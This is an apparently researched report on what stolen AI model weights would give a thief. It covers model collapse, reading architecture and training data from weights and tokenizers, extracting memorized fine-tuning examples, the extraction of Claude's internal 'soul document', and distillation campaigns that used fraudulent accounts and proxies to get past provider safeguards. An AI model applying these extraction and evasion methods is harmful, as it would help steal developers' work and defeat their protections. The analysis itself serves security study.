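If each new model trains on the previous one's output, quality can fall with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse, a term from work by Ilia Shumailov and co-authors. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes three sources of error that accumulate: a finite sample misses rare cases, the model can't represent the data exactly, and training doesn't find the best model possible.

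Sampling alone can erase rare knowledge. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact. A model learns this frequency exactly and generates 1,000 documents, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing, later models cannot recover it. If each model repeats this process, the chance that the fact has disappeared after five generations is about 73%. Common facts survive much longer, so average scores may hardly change at first.

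Accumulating data means training each generation on the human text and all the synthetic text so far. The original 1,000 documents stay in every training set, so the fact can't disappear from the data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulating data and replacing it can lead to sharply different results. The outcome also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the size of the training set changes.

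Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which errors level off when data accumulates, but it also cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. Kang and colleagues describe a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse. That experiment used a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories.

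Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of model collapse. Shumailov's work describes a decline over many generations. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a single round of training on poor synthetic text can cause collapse.

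Kang and colleagues looked for damage after a single round of training on synthetic text, the case closest to a thief's first student model. They found none with rewritten web text. When they extrapolated their fitted curves to unlimited data and model size, almost every mixture containing synthetic text reached a lower loss than web text alone. Training on synthetic textbooks produced some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict, especially in small runs. Their largest models had only 3 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a frontier-sized student.

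A training set may not need to contain human text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training language models entirely on synthetic data, though such data can still draw on human writing through the seeds used to generate it.

For a thief, model collapse is a greater risk in later generations than in the first. The stolen model learned from a huge amount of human text, and the thief can mix its output with more human text. The risk grows if each student model generates the training data for the next. Outside checks, such as testing generated solutions, help because they add information that the generator did not provide.

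### Checking work outside mathematics and code

A conventional program can check a numerical answer or run code, but it can't judge whether a legal argument is sound or a research plan is promising. Developers usually have another model grade such answers against a rubric, and the best grader available to a thief is probably the stolen model itself.

A model that judges its own answers will miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe for children, it will both give that advice and approve it. In the earlier formula, f would be close to 1 for the errors the generator makes most often, even if the judge catches most other kinds of errors. A judge from a different developer would make different mistakes, but it might be too weak to follow a frontier model's reasoning.

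During reinforcement learning, Kimi K2 acted as a judge of its own answers to open-ended requests, comparing them in pairs and ranking them by a set of rubrics. To keep the judge accurate, the Kimi Team kept updating it with results from tasks that a program could check, intending this to improve its judgment of open-ended answers too. The team also trained a separate model to detect factual claims that the provided material didn't support.

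A thief with enough checkable tasks could copy these methods. They work most reliably when the judge can check an answer against evidence it has been given, such as a summary against its source. Original work on hard questions is where the stolen model's answers would be most valuable, but the methods are least reliable there because a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one.

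## What the weights reveal about how the model was trained

A thief who wants to build better models than the stolen one, not just copy it, would like to know how the developer made it. Banerjee expects the weights to show little beyond the model's architecture, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind the model.

The two views differ less than they seem to, and mainly over how much a thief could learn about the training data and methods. The RAND report counts architecture as an algorithmic insight, along with training methods and ways of choosing data, so a thief who can see only the architecture has still learned some of the insights. Banerjee makes an exception for models trained on the developer's internal documents, and concedes in a note that a thief might learn more through attacks such as model inversion, which works backward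 from a model to its training data.

Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models and small research models whose training data is known, so researchers can check their answers. A thief could use the same methods but usually couldn't check the results.

### The architecture

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released for download in August 2025, show how much of a model's design can be read from its files. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* gives their main dimensions. *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch*, a personal blog post, adds details such as the width, and *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weights models since GPT-2* describes the numerical format. The table shows where to find these facts in the files of the smaller model, which has 21 billion parameters.

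| Property | Value | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | Number of repeated sets of tables |
| Width | 2,880 | Dimensions of most tables |
| Vocabulary | 201,088 tokens | Rows in the table of token values |
| Experts per layer | 32 | Dimensions of the table that chooses experts |
| Experts used per token | 4 | Configuration |
| Attention heads | 64 for queries, 8 for keys and values | Configuration |
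| Attention window | 128 tokens in every other layer | Configuration |
| Numerical format | 4.25 bits per weight in the expert layers | Format of the stored numbers |

The odd figure of 4.25 bits comes from storing each weight in 4 bits and adding an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights.

The dimensions of the tables can fit more than one design. This model has 64 query heads of 64 values each, while the Qwen3 model that the blog post compares it with has 32 query heads of 128 values each, and both produce 4,096 values per token. A thief without the configuration, which lists the number of heads, would have to look for other clues or try both designs.

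A commenter in the discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing* guessed that getting a model to run from only a list of named tables could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was. The upper figure seems far too high for a model built mostly from known parts, because the thief can test each guess by running the model on ordinary text, and a correct guess should usually lower the loss. But if several details are wrong at once, correcting one may not lower it noticeably.

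The configuration also contains some training history. For the smaller gpt-oss model, it lists an original context length of 4,096 tokens, a final one of 131,072, and the settings for YaRN, a public method for extending a model to longer texts. This indicates that OpenAI first trained the model on fairly short passages and later extended it to passages 32 times as long.

A thief who reads these settings learns what the developer chose but not why. OpenAI used 32 large experts per layer in this model and activates four for each token, while the Qwen3 model has 128 smaller ones and activates eight. Neither file shows which alternatives the developer tested or how much worse they were. A competitor could still use the settings of a leading closed model as a starting point instead of searching from scratch.

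### What the tokenizer shows about the data

Most developers build their tokenizer with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The tokenizer file lists the merges in order, so it ranks the pairs by how common they were in the sample.

*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate what kinds of text the sample contained. Suppose a sample consists of English and computer code, with English making up a share a. Out of every 1,000 adjacent pairs, "t" followed by "h" accounts for 30 in English and 6 in code, while two spaces in a row account for 1 in English and 50 in code. If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, they must have been at least as common in the whole sample:

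a + 50(1 − a) ≥ 30a + 6(1 − a)

This gives a ≤ 44/73, so English made up at most about 60% of the sample. Other merges set lower limits, and thousands of merges together can narrow the range to a precise estimate.

The method was accurate in tests on tokenizers made from known mixtures. When applied to released tokenizers, it estimated that non-English text made up 39% of the sample for GPT-4o and 47% for Mistral NeMo, and that code made up about 60% for GPT-3.5 and Claude. The method did not require weights, because the tokenizers were already available.

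These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Developers also reuse tokenizers. OpenAI slightly extended GPT-4o's tokenizer for gpt-oss, so the 39% estimate is a poor guide to gpt-oss's training data, which was mostly English.

#### Tokens the model rarely saw

The weights help show which parts of the vocabulary the model encountered in training. A language model stores a row of values, called an embedding, for each token. Training adjusts the embeddings of tokens that appear in the text. Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so the embedding of a token that never appears keeps shrinking.

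*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis from September 2025, measures the length of each embedding in gpt-oss (the square root of the sum of its squared values). About 936 embeddings have a length of about 2, while the longest exceed 240. The short ones belong to reserved tokens and a few byte values that probably never appeared in the training data. Many of the longest belong to words common in worked reasoning, such as "accordingly", "thereby" and "Let's", or to words connected with code. The analysis suggests that the last stage of training may have been reinforcement learning on coding, or that the training algorithm may simply have made larger updates to these words' embeddings.

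Unused embeddings could even show roughly how long the training ran. If each update multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay, the number of updates is approximately

n = ln(initial length / final length) / (ηλ)

If weight decay alone shrank an embedding to a quarter of its initial length, and the learning rate η times the decay coefficient λ averaged 0.00001, training took about 139,000 updates. A thief would have to guess η, λ and the initial length, so the result would be a rough estimate at best.

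Among non-English tokens, some of the longest embeddings belong to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites. To test whether the models had learned these phrases, the analyst asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 models to translate 50 such tokens, four times each. A model cannot work out the meaning of a token that never appeared in its training data. The models translated some of the phrases reliably and others never. Claude 4, which uses a different tokenizer, translated all of them, so the phrases are not hard to translate.

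Phrases that the models recognized tended to have more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub (rank correlation of about 0.45). GitHub might therefore be the source, but phrases that are common there are probably common elsewhere too. Many of the tokens that the models failed to recognize were probably in the text used to build the tokenizer but not in the training data, possibly because OpenAI removed most of the spam after building the tokenizer.

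GPT-5 uses almost the same tokenizer as gpt-oss, so the published weights of gpt-oss helped to reveal something about the training data of GPT-5, whose weights are still secret. A stolen model could reveal information about its developer's other models in the same way. The discovery itself, that some spam got through the filters, would be of little use to a competitor.

### Comparing a model with its base

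The numbers in a single set of weights are hard to trace back to their causes. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different weight settings compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, reorders the numbers without changing the model's output.

A base model and its fine-tuned version don't have this problem, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's arrangement and usually changes it only a little. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the total change made by fine-tuning. Several methods use this difference to study the fine-tuning data.

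#### Finding text with the same effect

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search public text for passages that would have moved the base model in the same direction as the unknown fine-tuning data. They score each passage x by

score(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the base weights, θ_f for the fine-tuned weights and ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss on the passage. The minus sign is there because training moves weights against the gradient. If fine-tuning changed two weights by +3 and −1, a passage that would push them by +2 and −1 scores 7, and one that would push them by +1 and +2 scores 1.

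Taking the passages with the highest scores gives many near-copies, so the method, called SELECT, picks one passage at a time and takes into account those already chosen. It also averages over several blends of the two models to imitate the checkpoints from a real training run. It uses only the gradients of the last layer to save compute. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

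In the main experiments, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples and then used SELECT to choose 1,000 passages from other text. They trained the base model on those passages and compared it with models trained on random passages or on the real data. The first three rows of the table give accuracy on classification tasks. The last two give perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better).

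| Task and model | Random passages | Selected passages | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, GPT-2 | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories, GPT-2 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web text, Llama 3.2 1B | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The passages chosen by SELECT closed between a third and four-fifths of the gap between random text and the real data. But for the smaller Llama model, choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity worked almost as well, at 2.63, without comparing weights. For the larger Llama model, this simpler method reached 2.76, so SELECT had a clearer advantage.

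SELECT finds substitutes for the training data rather than the data itself. In the Llama experiments, the selected passages were hardly any closer in meaning to the real data than random ones, with a distance of 1.329 against 1.331. In a separate check of this measure, replacing all the selected passages with real examples lowered the distance to 0.685. The results improved as Morris and colleagues raised the share of real examples in the pool of candidates. A thief might therefore be able to test whether a developer had used a particular public dataset.

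The method would take little compute even for a very large model. For the hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, running a billion tokens of candidate text through one blended checkpoint takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, or 70 hours on one H100 at 40% of its rated speed. It is less certain that the method would work, because Morris and colleagues cut every passage to 64 tokens and each fine-tuning run had a single narrow purpose. Frontier post-training mixes many kinds of tasks, often with long answers and reinforcement learning.

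#### Estimating the mixture

A competitor may care less about individual examples than about proportions, such as how much of the data was code or mathematics. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate these from the weights in three steps:

1. Blend the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 different proportions, to imitate the missing checkpoints between them.
2. At each blend, take sample texts from every category and measure how strongly each would push the model toward the fine-tuned weights. Average the results for each category.
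3. Convert these averages into estimated shares, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network. To train the network, fine-tune the base model on many known mixtures and measure the averages for each.

Huang and colleagues tested this on BERT and GPT-2, two small, old language models, using four datasets with 3 to 10 categories each. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the models on 40 different mixtures. The next table gives the average error in the estimated category shares, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

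| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Testing whether individual texts were in the training data | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with a fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

Compared with assuming equal shares, the best version of WARP reduced the error by 70% for BERT but by only a third for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's language models. An average error of 10 points would be too large to settle most questions about a training recipe.

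Blending the two endpoints worked better than using the real intermediate checkpoints, which gave errors of 0.074 for BERT and 0.121 for GPT-2 with a trained network. This helps a thief, who is unlikely to have the real checkpoints. But WARP needs samples from the same source as the training data, already sorted into the right categories. In the experiments, these were classes within one dataset, such as news topics or the star ratings of reviews. A thief would have to guess which sources a developer used before estimating their shares.

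#### Comparing predictions

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits instead of their weights. They run both models over ordinary web text and, at each position, calculate how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the logit of every token:

Δ(v) = z_fine-tuned(v) − z_base(v)

Researchers compare a model's logits before and after fine-tuning, record the tokens whose logits increased most at each position, and count which ones appear most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher logit even in unrelated text. The increase can be far too small for the model ever to write the word there, so comparing logits reveals more than comparing answers.

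The method still worked when Kocher and colleagues diluted the fine-tuning documents with twice as much ordinary text. In models with deliberately planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. A variant groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, it separated the two subjects and also found a group of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. The comparison therefore revealed part of the data's format as well as its subject.

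Diff Mining was designed for auditors looking for hidden behavior, and it provides clues about the training data rather than the data itself. A thief might learn, for example, that a developer had trained heavily on chip design. But the post-training of a frontier model covers so many subjects that the list of raised tokens could be long and hard to interpret. The most useful discovery would probably be a subject the thief didn't expect.

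#### When the base model is missing

All three methods need the model as it was before fine-tuning, which a thief will probably have only if they reached the developer's research storage.

Two successive versions of an assistant might work instead, if the developer made the newer one by training the older one further. Comparing them would then show what changed between the releases, which could be what a competitor most wants to know. If the developer trained the newer version from scratch, comparing weights would be useless, but Diff Mining could still compare the logits if both versions used the same tokenizer.

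None of these experiments recovers the data for a full pretraining run. Pretraining starts from random weights, which a thief is unlikely to have, and moves them much further than fine-tuning does. The effect of a passage on the weights also changes during training, so a straight line from the initial to the final weights approximates a long run less accurately than a short one.

### Asking another model to read the weights

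AI models can now interpret the weights of small networks directly. Takehi and co-authors gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of a small game-playing network, and it identified the game. It could not identify which of two language models was sycophantic from their weights alone, but it could after also inspecting their attention patterns.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how much such answers depend on the weights. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights as text, without any tools. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of animals and vehicles, for networks trained on it, but it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each table, which broke the network, Claude still guessed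 CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

In another test, Ahmed changed the order of the network's outputs. Claude correctly found which outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order of CIFAR-10's categories, so it called the airplane output "bird". It had worked out the grouping from the weights and taken the names from what it already knew about the dataset.

Claude correctly inferred that one network's training had stopped after about three updates. It used the default settings of common training software and the running averages stored by batch normalization, a component that most large language models don't have. Traces of the training procedure can therefore survive in a weights file, but a frontier model may have none that are as easy to read. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model also has 8 million times as many weights as these classifiers.

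Ahmed's results come mostly from single runs with one model, and they don't contradict the findings about GPT-6 Astra. But they show that a correct guess about training data is weak evidence if the dataset is famous. A thief who asked a stolen model how its developer made it would have the same problem. A plausible description of a training method might reflect published papers or other companies' models rather than how the stolen model was trained.

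### Making the model recite its training examples

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found that the leading base models of the time had all memorized a significant amount of their training text. Extracting this text from a chatbot is harder because a customer can't make it continue raw text, and because post-training may have taught it to refuse. Someone with the weights controls the entire input and can get around the first obstacle.

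Barbero, Gu and colleagues used this control to recover post-training examples in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). Developers mark the turns of a conversation with special tokens that usually appear only in post-training. When the researchers gave a model only the tokens that open a user's turn, it wrote a user's question followed by an answer, often close to an example it had trained on.

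They generated a million such samples with OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose developers have published its 939,000 fine-tuning examples, and searched those examples for the closest match to each sample. They found almost no copies when they compared the texts character by character, but at least ten times as many when they compared meanings, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced an arithmetic question and its solution but changed some of the wrong answer options. The two versions scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity in meaning but only 0.699 for similarity in characters.

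The model was much more likely to reproduce an example if its pretraining data contained similar ones, or if the same problem appeared in many versions. The developer's most original examples are therefore probably among the hardest to recover, which limits what a thief could gain.

The recovered text was nevertheless good training data. After removing bad samples, Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on about 930,000 recovered examples. It averaged 49.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for the same model trained on the original examples. It did better on grade-school mathematics (78.5% against 73.8%) and much worse at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%).

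This result doesn't show how much the memorized examples contributed. Any capable model can generate useful questions and answers, and training on them is a form of text-only distillation, so some of the benefit would remain even if the model had memorized nothing. A thief can train on the samples without knowing which are real, but would need to know that to study the developer's methods. The thief couldn't check the samples against the original data, as Barbero and colleagues did.

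#### Examples from reinforcement learning

Barbero and colleagues also found memorized examples from reinforcement learning. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers and doesn't directly train it to write the questions. They generated 100,000 samples with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on published mathematics problems, and found some of those problems word for word in the output. Reinforcement learning had also made the model more likely to generate many of the training questions, in some cases raising the probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

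They then tested whether the recovered problems could replace the originals. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 57,000 of the original problems and had it generate new ones. After removing problems that were incomplete or wrong, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on 57,000 of those that remained. The second model performed about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks.

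This is the most valuable of these results for a thief, who usually doesn't get the reinforcement learning tasks. But it covers only problems with a short answer, where the question and answer make up the whole task. For a programming or office task, the thief would also need the simulated environment and the program that grades the work. A model might recite the instructions for such a task, but its training input may never have included the code for the environment or the grader.

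### Internal documents

The best-known recovery of an internal document from a closed model was made without access to the weights. In late 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Richard Weiss tried to extract its system message, the hidden instructions that a developer places before a conversation. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model kept producing a section called "soul_overview". Weiss regenerated one response ten times, and the only difference he saw was a missing parenthesis. The full text was about 14,000 tokens long.

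The text described the character and values that Anthropic wanted the model to have. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that the company had used it in training. She specified that the training included supervised learning, in which a model learns from example text, in a statement quoted in WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025). *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026), which covers Anthropic's release of the full document in January 2026, reports that the document was not part of the system prompt. The official version has more than 35,000 tokens, but Anthropic may have expanded the document in the meantime, so the difference in length doesn't show how much Weiss missed.

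This case supports Banerjee's exception, because a developer trained a model on an internal document and an outsider got the model to reproduce it. But the document described how Claude should behave, not how to train a model. A commenter on Banerjee's post doubted that current models have learned their developers' algorithmic secrets in this way.

If a developer trains a model on its internal code and research notes, someone who steals the weights could learn much more than the architecture. The RAND report treats this as a real risk and recommends controlling the use of algorithmic insights as training data from the second of its five security levels onward, alongside basic measures such as disk encryption. The risk will probably grow as developers use AI for more of their own research, because a model trained on such material would be more useful to their staff.

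Weights would also make such documents easier to find. A thief could prompt the model with thousands of different openings without the developer noticing, and see the probability it gave each next token. Long stretches in which almost every token has a probability near 1 are a sign of memorized text. They don't prove that the text is secret, because models also memorize famous public documents.

### What leaves little trace

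The evidence supports Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on data, since researchers have recovered training examples and the rough mix of training data from weights. It mostly supports Banerjee on training methods. The RAND report itself says that some insights are virtually invisible from outside, such as a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious signature. The table lists four parts of a developer's work that are especially hard to recover.

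| Part of the work | What the model may show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Nothing known | The alternatives the developer tried and why they failed |
| Filtering code | Gaps in the model's knowledge | The rules and thresholds that removed the text |
| Training infrastructure | The numerical format of the weights | The software that ran the training and handled failures |
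| Reward design | Habits that the rewards encouraged | The graders, the criteria and their relative importance |

A model's weights can show an effect of data filtering without showing that filtering caused it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* says the company removed hazardous material, especially about biological threats, from the training data by reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o. Someone with only the weights might notice that the model was weak on these subjects, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had filtered the text, never collected it or trained the model to forget it. They also could not learn how the filter recognized dangerous passages.

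Changes to the training algorithm are even harder to detect. For example, Cursor removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, and outsiders know this only because Cursor published it. No known method would detect the change from the finished weights, because many combinations of rewards and settings could produce a similar model.

Reward design leaves somewhat more evidence, because a thief can test the model's habits. If the model writes short answers to easy questions and long ones to hard questions, its developer may have used a length penalty like Cursor's, but training on example conversations written in that style could have had the same effect. A thief can copy the habits by distillation without knowing the rewards, but would have to design new rewards to improve on those habits with reinforcement learning.

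## How much more the weights give than paid access or open models

A company that wants to learn from a stronger model has two alternatives to theft. It can pay for a closed model's answers and train on them, which gives it a strong teacher but restricted access. Or it can download an open-weight model, which gives it full access to a weaker teacher. The added value of stolen weights is whatever they offer beyond the better of these two.

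Most evidence about paid access comes from US developers and government agencies accusing competitors, so it is largely one side's account. The best recent measurement of open-weight models comes from a US government testing center.

### The record of distillation through paid access

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. Google cited a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers systematically, according to Just Security.

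Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed account from that month, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three wanted Claude's reasoning or its skill at using tools and writing code. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

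In a letter to two US senators dated June 10, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to The Standard. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February.

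The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. Z.AI alone took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to CyberInsider's account of the advisory.

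### Replies and doubts

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The claim about American developers has some support, since Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

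Some dates in the advisory also don't fit. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have combined earlier and later activity, but the original R1 came out in January 2025 and can't have learned from either model. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make the advisory weak evidence about which model learned from which.

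Independent researchers had already objected to similar claims in July, when US officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. They cited a lack of evidence, and some stressed Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic has since said, in its September report, that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Outsiders still can't check the attributions, which rest on IP addresses, account details and other records that the accusers hold.

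The size of the distillers' gains is harder to establish. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which measure effort rather than benefit. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary published by the legal research group LawAI, notes that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax but builds some of China's most powerful models. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that distillation matters so much, but Anthropic could count only the exchanges with Claude that it detected. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, though it has a commercial interest in the question.

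### How much text the distillers collected

Anthropic counts exchanges rather than tokens, so the table assumes that each exchange produced 2,000 tokens. It compares the totals with a pretraining run of 20 trillion tokens.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Share of 20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.0015% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.03% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.13% |
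| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | 151 million | 302 billion | 1.5% |

The 16 million exchanges in the February report come to an estimated 32 billion tokens, or 0.16% of the pretraining run. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because a grade may take a few dozen tokens while a long piece of code may take many thousands.

Such amounts are too small to replace pretraining but large for post-training. The open model OLMo 2 13B was fine-tuned on 939,000 examples, and there are 160 times as many Alibaba exchanges. Many would be unusable as examples, since some fail or repeat others and a single agent task can take dozens of exchanges. Still, a company with this much text from a frontier model is unlikely to need the weights just to get more examples of ordinary conversations or code.

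Someone with the weights could still produce the text faster and more privately. At the generation speed assumed earlier for a stolen model with 100 billion active parameters, a thousand H100 chips would generate 32 billion tokens in under two days and 302 billion in 16 days. Alibaba's campaign used thousands of fraudulent accounts and took about three months.

Paid access may also come to yield less data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence shows that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would reduce Alibaba's estimated 302 billion tokens to between 3 billion and 30 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the company put the fall in extracted reasoning tokens at 10 to 100 times. Anthropic can't measure distillation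 it fails to detect, so some of the apparent decline may be traffic that is now better hidden.

### What a customer doesn't get

The developer runs the model and decides what each customer sees. A thief who holds the weights escapes most of these limits.

| Limit | Customer | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Few or none | All, for any text |
| Reasoning text | Often a summary or nothing | Every token the model writes |
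| Altered answers | Possible without notice | Only changes trained into the model |
| Volume | Limited by price, usage caps and detection | Limited by the holder's own chips |
| Region and identity | Checks, bans and closed accounts | No restriction |
| New versions | Available on release | Another theft |

#### Probabilities and reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, makes the same distinction between authorized and unauthorized distillation. A developer distilling its own model can use its output probabilities and internal activations, while outsiders often have only the model's answers.

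Developers also typically hide a model's full reasoning. Claude's API instead returns a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's servers use to look up the reasoning in later requests. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, a customer who gets only the answer has less than 5% of the text and can't see which approaches the model tried and abandoned.

Distillers have worked hard to get the rest. One lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Anthropic says Alibaba used reasoning collected from Claude to help train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

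A distiller may not get the model's original reasoning through paid access. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. A model that already knows the answer can produce a tidy explanation without any wrong turns, so a student model trained on it would get less practice at noticing and correcting mistakes. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can save the reasoning as the model writes it, along with the token probabilities.

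#### Altered answers

The three agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the collected text less useful. Distillers already run quality checks to detect whether a provider has degraded its answers, according to CyberInsider.

Critics quoted by Stan object that secretly altered answers would also reach ordinary customers. This is hard to avoid when distillers are rare. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector flags 95% of distillers and 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it flags 950 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers. If all accounts were equally active, more than nine in ten of the altered answers would go to ordinary customers. A developer can reduce the error by waiting for stronger evidence, but that gives distillers more time.

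A thief avoids the protections that the developer applies outside the model, because those don't come with the weights. In February, Anthropic said it was also developing safeguards in the model itself, which could survive a theft. The thief might then have to detect them and train them away.

#### Region, volume and new versions

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Distillers get around this through proxy services that resell access and replace each closed account with a new one. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A developer would get no such warning if a thief distilled from stolen weights on their own machines.

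One advantage of paid access over theft is that it keeps up with new releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A thief has only the version they stole and would have to steal again to get a newer one.

### What text alone can achieve

On-policy distillation normally requires the teacher's probabilities, but Chi and colleagues showed how to train a substitute scorer from text alone. Their method has four steps:

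1. Collect one answer from GPT-5-Chat to each of 200,000 chat prompts.
2. Fine-tune the student on these answers for one pass. At the same time, train a second model, the discriminator, to give the teacher's answers higher scores than the student's. It starts as a copy of the student with an added output for the score.
3. Have the student write its own answers, and use the discriminator's scores as rewards in GRPO.
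4. Keep training the discriminator on the student's latest answers while the student improves, for two more passes.

The discriminator's loss for each prompt is

loss = −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

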